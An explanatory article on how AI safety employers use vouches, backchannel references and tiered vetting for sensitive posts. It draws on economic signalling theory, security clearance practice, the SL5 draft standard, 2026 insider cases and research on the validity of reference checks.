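# Vouching and backchannel references in hiring for sensitive AI safety work

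## What informal character checks are and why AI safety employers use them

In an informal character check, an employer asks people who know a job candidate whether the candidate is trustworthy. Employers in most trades do this, but the checks carry unusual weight in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, because some of its jobs give newcomers access to material that would do great damage in the wrong hands. Employers in the field include the companies that build the most capable AI models, nonprofits that test those models, think tanks, funders and government bodies. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing about hiring in the field, notes that some government posts may require a security clearance. Private employers usually have no access to state vetting, so they rely on interviews, work tests and what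 other people will tell them.

### Vouches, references and whispers

A vouch is a statement by someone who knows a candidate that the candidate is competent or trustworthy, and it puts the speaker's own reputation at some risk. A referee is anyone an employer asks about a candidate. A referee named by the candidate gives a listed reference, and any other referee gives a backchannel reference. Holloway's *Checking References*, part of a guide to technical recruiting, adds that whoever referred a candidate for the job is also implicitly a reference. Either kind of reference may include a vouch, but a referee who confirms only the dates of employment has not vouched for the candidate. A whisper network is an informal chain through which people privately warn one another about someone's conduct.

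A hypothetical candidate, Ines, applies to a nonprofit that tests unreleased AI models for dangerous knowledge of biology. Tom, an engineer there, worked with her for a year on an earlier project. Without being asked, he tells the hiring manager that Ines does careful work and that he would share any of his own files with her. This is a vouch because Tom knows colleagues will remember that he spoke up for her if she later leaks a test result.

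The manager then calls the two former supervisors Ines listed as references on her application. Both praise her, as expected, since she chose them. Missouri State University's *6.2 Off-the-List Reference Calls* presumes that listed references will be favorable, and requires at least one call to someone not on the list in searches for faculty, academic administrators and professional staff.

So the manager looks further. She messages a friend, Leila, who once worked in the same office as Ines. Leila replies that Ines was very good but talked about unpublished results at parties. This reply is a backchannel reference. Osman (2022), in *Soliciting Back-Channel References*, describes hiring teams finding such referees through a candidate's LinkedIn connections or mutual acquaintances, often without the candidate's knowledge. Some recruiters consider these referees more reliable because they think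 a tie to the hiring team encourages honesty. That is practitioners' opinion, and a referee who is candid with a friend may still be unfair to Ines. Backchannel checks can also be done openly. *Undisclosed off-list reference checks*, a critical essay on faculty hiring, uses "undisclosed" only when the employer neither clears the contact with the applicant beforehand nor tells the applicant whom it asked. If the manager had told Ines that she might ask around, Leila's reply would still have been a backchannel reference, but a disclosed one.

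A week later, at a conference, a researcher from another organisation takes one of the nonprofit's staff aside and suggests being a bit careful about what they tell Ines. The researcher heard this from someone else, so the warning has reached the employer through a whisper network. It includes no details, and the manager cannot tell whether it stems from a second incident or from Leila's story being passed around.

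Johnson (2025), in *'Whisper networks' don't work as well online as off*, explains that people keep such warnings vague to protect themselves from repercussions. Listeners work out the meaning from how the speaker treats others, a drop in the voice, and existing trust between the two. A warning loses most of those cues when it travels beyond people who know the speaker. Johnson's evidence comes from 20 interviews, reported in *The purpose of whisper networks* (2023), with people who had taken part in networks that warn women about sexual harassers at work, often where formal reporting was risky or useless. It is an open question whether similar networks carry good information about leaking or loose talk, because people who suspect a colleague of leaking are frequently guessing, whereas a target of harassment knows what happened to her.

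### What the employer cannot see

Ines knows far better than the nonprofit whether she keeps secrets. Economists call this hidden information. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, describes its effect on a market. In George Akerlof's model, a share λ of the goods on offer are bad and worth L to a buyer, and the rest are good and worth H. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, λL + (1 − λ)H. Any seller who values a good item above that average withdraws it, while the bad items stay on the market.

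This problem is serious in sensitive work because an unreliable hire can do so much damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reliable hire is worth 100 to the employer and an unreliable one is worth −400. If one candidate in ten is unreliable, the average candidate is worth 0.1 × (−400) + 0.9 × 100 = 50, and a reliable person with an alternative worth 70 goes elsewhere. If one in five is unreliable, the average falls to zero, and the employer does no better hiring strangers than hiring nobody, even though most candidates are reliable.

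Michael Spence applied the problem to hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot directly observe how productive an applicant will be, so Spence treated each hire as a lottery ticket whose value the employer guesses from what it can see about the applicant. Applicants can improve the guess by sending a signal, such as a degree, but the signal separates good applicants from bad only if sending it takes sufficiently more money or effort for the bad ones.

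Such signals are plentiful for skill. Working software or a good answer on a work test is much harder for an unskilled person to produce. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that the leaders surveyed strongly urged applicants to publish their work for this reason. There are almost no comparable signals for discretion. Someone who has kept secrets for ten years has no product to show, and someone who means to leak can behave impeccably through an afternoon of interviews. A vouch comes closer to meeting Spence's condition, because people who have betrayed their colleagues' confidence should find it harder to get those colleagues to speak for them, but only if the colleagues found out.

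Heath (2018), in *Why Do Firms Hire Using Referrals*, offers a rival explanation of why a vouch might work. Heath studied Bangladeshi garment factories and argued that a firm gains from a referral because it can punish the worker who made it if the recruit's output is low. The data did not fit models in which referrals help firms pick out workers who are better in ways the firm cannot see. On this account, Tom's vouch is useful mainly because Ines would not want to get Tom in trouble. It is unclear how far this applies to AI safety, because a factory can see low output, but an employer may never discover a leak and so could not punish anyone for it. Smith (2016) found that people who help others get jobs vary in the risk they perceive and in how they screen the people they help, so a candidate may lack a vouch simply because their friends are cautious.

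The premise that candidates know their own reliability fits someone who plans to sell a secret, but it fits a careless person much less well. People who talk too freely often think of themselves as discreet, so a former colleague may know more about their reliability than they do. Asking around therefore seems better suited to finding carelessness than planned betrayal, which the betrayer tries to hide.

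### Three kinds of sensitive work

In security, insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access leaks, steals or sabotages, whether deliberately or through carelessness. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the lessons of personnel security to AI systems, starts from the observation that human insiders vary in trustworthiness and that outsiders may subvert them. The harm an insider can do depends heavily on the kind of material they handle.

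Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A disloyal engineer might give them to a foreign state or a competitor, or post them publicly. The developer cannot then get the copy back, monitor how people use it, or cut off a dangerous user, and the new holder can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A careless engineer can cause the same loss by leaving a password in a shared script.

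An information hazard is true information that could cause harm if it spread, such as a method for making a weapon. People who test models for dangerous abilities routinely handle such information, because they can't grade a model's answers without knowing what a correct dangerous answer looks like. A disloyal employee could give that material to someone who wants to use it. Careless leaks are perhaps more likely, through a document with the wrong sharing setting, a paper with one detail too many, or an anecdote over dinner. Computer security protects this information less well than it protects model weights, because a person can memorize the important part. The job also requires judgement about which facts are hazardous, which even well-meaning people may lack.

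Confidential policy work includes draft legislation, a government's negotiating position, test results that a company has shared privately with officials, and the identity of a whistleblower. Leaking a draft bill to a lobbyist may stop it from passing. Exposing a source may end that person's career, and other sources will notice. Close social ties in the field make slips easy. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes Bay Area safety researchers whose close friends and partners work in the same office or at a leading AI company, so a regulator's adviser can reveal something to the company under discussion through a remark at home. Someone who leaks policy information is also more likely than someone who steals model weights to believe the public had a right to know, and a referee who agrees may not think the leak is worth mentioning.

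Former colleagues will know more about some kinds of behaviour than others. If a candidate talks carelessly about drafts and results, other people hear it. But few candidates have ever had the chance to steal the weights of a leading model, so a referee who vouches for them on that point is extrapolating.

### What hiring managers told MATS Research

The best available account of how much AI safety employers rely on personal endorsement comes from MATS Research, which runs a programme pairing early-career researchers with mentors. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included AI companies, nonprofit and for-profit safety groups, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most interviews concerned technical work, with fewer on governance. Teichman's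 report synthesises impressions and is not a quantitative study, so it doesn't give the number of interviewees who held each view.

Its main finding on hiring is that the "dominant hiring signal" is direct experience of working with a candidate or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, which is more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. The endorsement has to come from a calibrated referee, meaning one whose past judgements the employer knows well enough to interpret their praise or criticism. Ordinary academic letters don't meet this standard because, as one remark in the report puts it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

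MATS traces this to a shortage of senior people. Many capable juniors want to enter the field, but each senior researcher can supervise only a few before the quality of supervision drops. Organisations therefore look for people who can work almost unsupervised from the start, because a hire who needs close attention takes up senior researchers' limited time. They want evidence gathered over months, and the interviewees said that even a three-month research fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close direction.

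*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion about selective hiring, but it relies largely on the MATS interviews, so it adds little independent evidence. It estimates that fellowship programmes, many of which accept fewer than 3% of applicants, may produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. It also suggests that generalists, for whom few programmes exist, probably have their best chance through personal connections. Barnes's survey of 38 leaders puts more emphasis on public work, which people unknown to the employer can produce. The two findings are compatible if public work gets a candidate noticed and an endorsement then decides the hire, though neither source tested this. MATS also has some stake in its own finding, because it recommends that mentors write standardised evaluations of departing fellows, which programmes like its own would supply.

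Convenience may be part of the reason employers rely on endorsements. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that when a stranger applies, he thinks "Well, now I have to vet you", and that someone already known is "just so much easier". Employers who use endorsements to avoid serious hiring mistakes have a reason to care whether the endorsements are accurate, but if they use them to save effort, the method's popularity is weak evidence that it works.

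### Good at the work, safe with secrets

MATS suggests that mentors' evaluations cover research taste, speed of execution, quality of communication and independence, among other things. None of these listed qualities concerns keeping information confidential. As far as the report shows, the "dominant hiring signal" is about skill, so it isn't evidence that AI safety employers have found a good way to check discretion.

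Trust researchers distinguish competence from character. In *When does competence matter*, Zheng et al. (2023) define competence as whether people can deliver, whatever they intend, and character as whether they intend to deliver what they can. The two call for different evidence. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) review studies of how people judge each quality and report that people take one outstanding performance as good proof of skill, because they assume an incompetent person could not have managed it. People give little credit for one honest act, since dishonest people also behave honestly when it suits them or when someone is watching, but they treat one dishonest act as decisive evidence of dishonesty.

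These findings describe how people judge, and those judgements may be wrong. But the reasoning about honest acts seems sound for secrets. A referee can see a candidate's skill by watching them solve a hard problem, but learns very little about their discretion from a year of working together without a leak, unless the candidate had something worth leaking and a chance to leak it unnoticed. The other half of the asymmetry is more worrying, because a single story of indiscretion, true or not, can outweigh years of good conduct.

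Zheng et al. ran four experiments on how competence and character combine to affect trust, using a modified trust game. One player decides how much money to send to another, who must then pass a test of ability or the money is lost. If the receiver passes, the money is multiplied and the receiver chooses whether to share it. Senders could therefore lose money through the receiver's incompetence or greed. Competence raised trust only when the receiver's character looked good, and it counted for less as character worsened. Character had less effect when the rules limited the receiver's freedom to misbehave. By analogy, an employer with tight access controls can hire mainly on skill, but a six-person nonprofit where everyone can open every folder must also weigh character. A referee from a tightly controlled workplace may also never have had reason to think about a colleague's character.

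Keeping secrets safe is partly a skill. Someone with complete integrity can still forward the wrong attachment, and a referee who says "I'd trust her with anything" may be thinking only of her motives.

Tom said both that Ines does careful work and that he would share any file with her. He watched her work carefully for a year, but he may trust her with files only because he likes her. The manager can find out by asking whether he ever gave her anything confidential and what she did with it. Leila's remark about the parties bears only on whether Ines keeps secrets, and it is fully consistent with the praise from both supervisors. If the manager sums up the four conversations as "mostly positive", she leaves out the only information about the job's particular danger.

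## Matching the depth of the check to the access a job gives

How much Leila's remark should worry the manager depends on what Ines could access in the job. Before talking to anyone, an employer can work out the worst thing someone in the job could do alone and decide how much checking that justifies. A manager who starts from the candidate instead may check strangers thoroughly and friends lightly, whatever the job.

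A rough calculation shows why the post should come first. Let p be the chance that a new hire will do serious harm, d the chance that a check reveals this in time, and H the harm in dollars. On average, the check prevents p × d × H of damage. It is worth doing if that exceeds the expense of running it plus the loss from wrongly turning away good candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 1 in 200 and d is 1 in 5. The check is then worth $200 for a post whose holder could do $200,000 of damage, $20,000 where the damage could reach $20 million, and $2 million where it could reach $2 billion.

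Nobody knows p or d for AI safety jobs, and it may not be possible to put a sensible price on a stolen model. But H probably differs between two posts at the same employer by a much larger factor than p or d, so an employer can rank its posts fairly well while knowing little about its candidates. Where p varies, it probably rises with H, since a foreign intelligence service has little reason to place someone in a job that neither gives valuable access nor leads to it.

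US federal regulations (eCFR) require agencies to assign a sensitivity level to each post whose holder could do material harm to national security. The highest level includes posts that need access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of closely held intelligence.

### What three posts can reach

At the nonprofit where Ines has applied, an operations assistant books rooms, pays invoices and orders laptops. The obvious risks are a stolen payment or a leaked travel plan. To guard against these, it seems enough to confirm the candidate's identity and past jobs and to call one listed reference about reliability with money. But in a small organisation the assistant often manages everyone's accounts as well, and can then usually reset the director's password and read the director's mail. Because a job title can hide this kind of access, the employer should sort posts by a list of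 the accounts, folders and rooms each one gives access to. If the assistant's list is alarming, it is generally easier to move the account rights to someone else than to investigate the assistant.

Ines would run biological evaluations, which would give her access to unreleased models as well as the test questions and answers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on export law and AI staff, points out that such models are typically more capable and less constrained than the public versions. She could therefore get hazardous information from them that nobody at the nonprofit had written down. A colleague who runs cyber evaluations has similar access, but a working attack program is a file that a thief can copy and use the same day. For both jobs, former colleagues may well have noticed any indiscretion, so the manager should speak to someone who has worked with Ines on confidential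 material and follow up on Leila's remark.

An engineer at an AI company who can move raw weights could cause the entire loss in one transfer, so this job justifies by far the most checking under the arithmetic above. But referees can only guess how a candidate would behave with access to the weights, so the company could spend heavily on interviews and still have a small d.

### Two published scales

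The more detailed of two schemes published in 2026 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI labs, government and data centres. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft dated March 2026, is written for a deliberately extreme threat, a state's top-priority operation with the equivalent of a thousand experts, years to work and up to a billion dollars. Under the draft, the employer gives every post one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to the protected models and the systems that guard them. The employer reviews each post's level every year and whenever the duties change. It also vets each person, has them sign an agreement, monitors them at work and vets them again at intervals.

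| Level | Vetting before access | Rescreening | Terms the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Background disclosure form and baseline checks | Every 18 months | Non-disclosure agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form, with deeper checks | Between 18 and 13 months | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form, with deeper checks again | Between 18 and 13 months | Also reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
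| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the candidate and referees | Between 18 and 13 months | Also notice of travel, and a second person's approval for critical operations |
| SenL-5, custodians of weights | Also verified interviews with the candidate and referees | Every 13 months | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

The draft sets rescreening intervals only for the highest and lowest levels, and leaves the exact definitions of the levels to a separate framework document. The next screening happens sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive role or monitoring raises an alarm.

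The intervals differ by only five months between the lowest and highest levels, so the levels differ mainly in interviews, monitoring and physical rules. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. Even a SenL-4 employee needs a SenL-5 escort, who logs what the visitor does. Thiergart and colleagues also reserve interviews with referees for the top two levels. The hiring managers MATS interviewed rely on endorsements much more generally.

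The weights engineer belongs at SenL-5, and the operations assistant at SenL-1 unless the post includes those account rights. Ines is harder to place because the levels follow access to models and infrastructure. A researcher who knows a dangerous laboratory method but never works with the weights could be placed at a lower level than the possible harm warrants.

Just Security proposes a simpler scale with three grades. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. Staff who query unreleased models or run biological, chemical or cyber evaluations would have a deeper review of their contacts with certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire, factors borrowed from government clearances, and continued vetting after hiring. These grades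 fit the three posts well, but the scheme is meant to address technology reaching foreign governments. Ines would pass a contacts review, because discussing results at a party doesn't involve a foreign country. A nonprofit that used this scale would still have to ask about ordinary carelessness.

Neither scheme comes with evidence that it catches more bad hires than a simpler check. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and leave open whether it can ever be enough for the threat they describe. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a later wording of the rule, would let a lab either enter a formal partnership in which government investigates and decides, or use the five levels by itself. The Task Force considers the partnership the strongest assurance, but it may need new legal authority. A six-person policy group is unlikely to need either, though it can copy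 the practice of grading posts before assessing people.

### How clearance investigators use referees

Both schemes borrow from the US security clearance. According to a guide to government vetting by RAND, a research organisation, an applicant must have a federal agency as sponsor and official duties that require classified information. A private lab therefore cannot get clearances for its staff on its own.

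Officials called adjudicators decide each case under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which took effect in 2017 and has thirteen guidelines. Three concern loyalty and outside pressure: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence (ties abroad that someone could exploit) and foreign preference (acting as though another country comes first). Seven more cover finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, sexual behaviour, criminal conduct and outside activities. Finances are included partly because a person in financial trouble may be easier to bribe. The remaining guidelines cover personal conduct, handling of protected information and use of information technology.

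Each guideline lists facts that raise a concern and facts that would reduce it. Adjudicators then look at the whole person, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, and whether they have changed. They resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. Leila's story would fall under the guideline on protected information, which covers negligent disclosure as well as deliberate leaks. An adjudicator would want to know whether the results were confidential, who heard them, how long ago this happened and whether anyone had warned Ines to stop. The nonprofit could usefully ask the same questions, but it should be more careful with the guidelines on health and private life, because employment law restricts what a private employer may ask about them.

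The way investigators find referees is perhaps more useful to a small employer than the list of factors. On a long questionnaire, the SF-86, a clearance applicant names three people who know them well, are not relatives, and between them have known the applicant for at least the past seven years. The applicant also names supervisors and people who knew them at recent addresses. Investigators interview some of these people and ask who else knows the applicant. They call the people they find this way developed references. A friend the applicant chose can easily lead investigators to a former flatmate the applicant would have left out.

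Investigators ask both groups mostly the same questions. They ask how the person knows the applicant and how often the two meet, then about the applicant's honesty, finances, drinking, drug use and foreign ties, and finally whether the person would recommend the applicant for a position of trust. They write up the answers, and an adjudicator who did not conduct the interviews makes the decision. An applicant who is turned down can usually appeal.

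A developed reference is a backchannel reference that the applicant has agreed to in advance by signing a release. The manager who messaged Leila had no agreement from Ines, no fixed questions and no written record, and she would judge the answer herself, knowing that it came from a friend. Those problems would be easy to fix. Even the full process misses some people, such as Edward Snowden, who held a top secret clearance when he copied files from the National Security Agency.

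### Nationality, contacts and the events of June 2026

A private lab's largest handicap in vetting is that it cannot search intelligence files. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in early June 2026, may offer a way round this. In it, President Trump gave the defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. A partnership may include "assisting with personnel vetting", sharing threat intelligence or running joint security exercises. Because vetting is only one option, an agency could carry out the instruction without vetting anyone, and a lab has no legal right to demand the help.

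Just Security proposes that the government withhold sensitive counterintelligence material and send the lab only a recommendation about access, which could also reduce conflicts with California's law on investigative reports. This is attractive for the lab, but an employee could lose the most important access their job gives on grounds that neither they nor their manager can examine. The arrangement therefore has some of the faults of an anonymous warning, and the recommendation would carry more authority.

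On June 12, a week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department took a blunter approach. It told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. According to Just Security, Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on June 30, but only for those two models. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at US labs from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

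The letter relied on an old principle of export law that giving controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Just Security argues that a person's contacts and conduct should decide access wherever the law allows. It cites defence export rules, under which nationality alone does not rule out certain transfers if the employer screens staff for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. These contacts include regular travel there, continuing ties with the country's agents or nationals, and business or financial links.

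Much of the case for this approach is that the alternative, barring people by nationality, would exclude many researchers. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are citizens, so a nationality bar would exclude fewer people than that, but still a large number. It would also do nothing about insiders born in the country. And if only a tiny share of any nationality would steal a model, nearly everyone the bar excluded would be harmless.

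Applied mechanically, the contacts test would flag most recent immigrants and in effect restore the nationality rule. A researcher who phones her parents in Shanghai each week and visits every winter, for example, has continuing contact with nationals of the country and travels there regularly. The test improves on the nationality rule only if a reviewer looks at what the contacts involve, which takes judgement and time. Supporters of a stricter rule can also argue that a foreign government may threaten an employee's family, however the employee has behaved. This risk is real, and a reviewer applying the contacts test can consider it, whereas a reference about the employee's honesty gives little information about it.

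Nationality will still matter in some jobs. Just Security acknowledges that no general licence exception covers Chinese nationals for the most controlled technology, and that the defence export rules have a policy of refusing them. It expects labs to exclude some employees from work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model. Someone in Ines's position could lose that part of the job without anyone doubting her character.

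### The recording device at OpenAI

A criminal case that began in autumn 2026 gives some idea of what vetting at hiring can miss. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that on about September 30, staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors have charged an engineer whom OpenAI hired in July 2025 with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. They have not charged him with stealing secrets, and no court had ruled on the charge by early December.

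Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that prosecutors now allege dozens of recordings, some with AI-generated transcripts that the engineer had sorted by date and content. They also describe messages with a member of the Saudi royal family about AI projects in the kingdom, including one exchange in May 2026. The engineer's lawyer disputes this account, writing in a motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). A judge released him on a $1 million bond in late November, and prosecutors then asked the court to revoke it.

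The published accounts do not cover how OpenAI vetted him or whether it called any referees, but they describe a history that would reassure most employers. *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026) reports that he attended MIT and Berkeley, had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and had worked in Bay Area technology for a decade. Former colleagues questioned in mid-2025 could have described that career. If the allegations are true, the messages were exchanged ten months after he was hired, and the device was discovered more than a year after. None of the reported allegations concerns conduct that a former colleague could have seen before he joined.

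A nationality rule might not have helped either. US export law does not count a permanent resident as a foreign person, so the restriction in the June letter would not have applied to him. Asking about foreign contacts was more likely to help, but mainly if the questions continued after hiring. On the SL5 timetable, a July 2025 hire at the highest level would have had a second screening in August 2026, after the alleged messages and before staff found the device. At the lowest level, the second screening would have been in January 2027. Someone who was planning to spy could also have left the contacts off the form.

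The evidence came from people and equipment on the premises. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), existing cameras had placed the engineer near the room, which he was not authorized to use, about six times in September. The room had no camera until OpenAI added one, which the FBI says recorded him entering and checking behind the television. The complaint also cites questions he asked a workplace software tool about meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

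The case shows a weakness in grading posts by the access they officially give. An engineer with modest computer permissions may get a low grade on that basis, but the alleged harm required only a way into a room. The employer's list of the access a post gives needs to include rooms the person could enter unnoticed. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers drew a related lesson, that AI companies need tighter control over what employees can reach. The case cannot settle how useful references are in general, because people rejected after a good reference check never become news.

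### Three dismissals over confidential information

Abdullahi (2026) reported on October 2, in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, that OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information. How the company had vetted them is not public, and its allegation does not establish that they did anything wrong.

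A reference might have been more useful here than in the recording case, since colleagues could have seen any carelessness in an earlier job. But Abdullahi connects the dismissals with a dispute about oversight and independent testing of AI, and a referee who sides with the researchers in such a dispute may disagree with the employer about what counts as a breach.

For a post of this kind, the manager would therefore learn more by asking a referee what Ines did when she disagreed with a decision to keep something confidential than by asking "Can I trust her?" The manager could also ask Ines, who may have thought about it carefully and has no reason to be ashamed of the answer. An employer should not treat willingness to raise safety concerns through lawful channels as a warning sign, particularly in a field that depends on people doing so.

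### What controls after hiring take off a vouch

An employer can reduce p × d × H to a manageable level by limiting the harm a hire could do instead of screening the hire. The invented hire discussed earlier has a 1 in 200 chance of stealing the weights. A reference check that catches a fifth of such people reduces the risk to 1 in 250. If two people must approve every transfer, and each independently has the same chance of being disloyal, the risk falls to 1 in 40,000. Real pairs will not do so well, because one person can recruit or deceive the other. But even if the second person approves half of all requests without looking, the risk is about 1 in 400, still lower than with the reference check.

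Thiergart and colleagues add a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the outgoing link carried at most ten gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to copy them. The limit works against both disloyal and careless engineers, even if the company misjudged them. If such measures cut the expected loss to a twentieth, the check worth $2 million in the earlier sum would be worth $100,000. That still justifies careful interviews, but the company would no longer have to rely on them alone to protect the model.

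Monitoring gives weaker protection, since it often finds a loss only after it has happened. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors allege that dozens of recordings were made before the arrest, and a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights. Monitoring does deter people and can give early warning. The US standards institute NIST, whose guidance Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, cites evidence that a pattern of disgruntled behaviour or conflict with colleagues often comes before some kinds of insider crime. A manager is well placed to notice such a pattern, which a reference from two years earlier cannot show. NIST also warns that searching personnel records for these signs raises serious privacy concerns. Most disgruntled employees steal nothing, and employees will soon stop complaining if their employer treats complaints as a security matter.

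These controls work best for the weights engineer and much less well for Ines, who could remember a method and repeat it elsewhere. Just Security recommends logging staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses. Those logs would help the nonprofit establish what she had seen, but not what she had told others. Hiring her therefore depends more on a vouch than hiring the engineer does, although the engineer could do more damage. The nonprofit can still limit what she could expose by giving her only the test questions she needs at first, then more in stages as colleagues see how she works.

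## How well references predict performance and misconduct

If hiring Ines depends on a vouch, the nonprofit needs some idea of how often vouches are right. Psychologists have mostly studied this for ordinary job performance. They score what referees say about each candidate and, once the people hired have worked for a while, correlate those scores with supervisors' ratings. This correlation, called the method's validity, is 0 if the scores have no connection with later performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly.

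The usual figure for the correlation between references and job performance is .26. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) report it in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, a summary of 85 years of research on 19 hiring methods, along with .23 for performance in job training. Both numbers come from a 1984 review of older studies.

### What a correlation of .26 is worth

An employer who always picks the candidate with the better references, out of two, will sometimes pick the worse worker. If reference scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the chance of picking the better worker is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the validity and arcsin is in radians. At a validity of .26, that chance is 58%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

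Even a small improvement can pay, because workers differ so much in what they produce. Schmidt and Hunter give a formula for the yearly gain from each person hired, compared with hiring at random:

gain = r × SD × z

Here SD is the standard deviation of workers' yearly output in dollars, and z is how many standard deviations above the average applicant the people hired scored. Schmidt and Hunter put SD at 40% of salary or more, which is at least $48,000 for a job that pays $120,000. An employer that hires the half of its applicants with the best references has a z of about 0.8, so the references are worth .26 × $48,000 × 0.8, or about $10,000 a year.

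Almost nobody hires at random, so references should be judged by what they add to other evidence. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions and interviewers score the answers, have a validity of about .42. If references were unrelated to interview scores, the best combination of the two would have a validity of √(.42² + .26²), or about .49. That improvement would be worth about $2,800 a year over the interview alone, and less if referees and interviewers notice the same things.

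This is still a good return on a few phone calls. *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), estimates 20 minutes for each structured call and recommends at least three, ideally once only a handful of finalists remain. But the formula covers only ordinary differences in output and leaves out the rare hire who does enormous damage, the main worry in sensitive work.

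### The 2022 revision

Many of the validity figures that Schmidt and Hunter reported are now out of date. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that researchers had been inflating them for decades through a statistical adjustment. Researchers can observe the performance only of people who got the job, and if the employer chose those people by their test scores, they will all have fairly high scores. This narrow range makes the test look less useful than it is, so researchers adjust the correlation between test scores and job performance upwards.

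The adjustment is sound when the employer used the test to hire. But in many studies, researchers gave the test to existing staff, whom the employer had chosen in some other way. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the range of scores among such staff is only slightly narrower than among applicants, and that the right adjustment is usually under 10%. Earlier reviewers had often added about 40%. Sackett and colleagues removed adjustments they could not justify and added newer studies. The table below shows the results, and its last column applies the two-candidate formula to the latest figure for each method.

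| Method | 1998 validity | 2022 validity | Picks the better of two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | 63% |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 | 61% |
| Test of general mental ability | .51 | .31 | 60% |
| Integrity test | .41 | .31 | 60% |
| References | .26 | not revised | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | 52% |

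Sackett and colleagues did not revise the figure for references. They repeated the old .26 in a list of methods they excluded for lack of information. Their main criticism concerned adjustments for a narrow range, which Schmidt and Hunter had been unable to make to the reference data, so it gives no reason to lower the figure. References therefore compare better with the other methods than they did in 1998, when their validity was about half that of an ability test.

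We can't conclude much from the published figure for references, because it doesn't show whether they are modestly useful everywhere or very useful in some settings and worthless in others. Sackett and colleagues criticize the 1984 review behind several of the excluded figures for reporting little beyond averages and omitting how much results varied between studies. That variation can be large. Structured interviews have an average validity of .42, but Sackett and colleagues estimate that it falls below .18 in about a tenth of settings.

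The .26 figure also comes from a period when referees spoke more freely. Schmidt and Hunter warn that it may no longer be accurate, because former employees began suing over bad references in the 1970s and 1980s. Many American employers responded by confirming only job titles and dates of employment, which predict almost nothing about how someone will work. A private conversation between two researchers who know each other well may predict performance better than the references in the old studies did, but those studies can't show whether it does.

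### Calls, questionnaires, letters and colleagues' ratings

Reference checks probably predict performance better when they are structured. In the 2022 figures, interviews with planned questions have more than twice the validity of unplanned ones, and there is no obvious reason why conversations with referees should be different. Taylor and colleagues (2004) studied structured telephone checks for customer-service jobs and found that referees' ratings predicted supervisors' later ratings of the people hired. Customer service is very different from testing AI models, but the method would transfer easily.

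Some employers send the same online questionnaire to several referees and average the answers. In field data from one such system, the scores predicted which hires the employer would later dismiss, but not which would resign. Average scores were similar across demographic groups. For an employer concerned about security, dismissal is a more relevant outcome than a supervisor's rating, but employers also dismiss people for poor work, and they can't dismiss someone for a leak they never detect.

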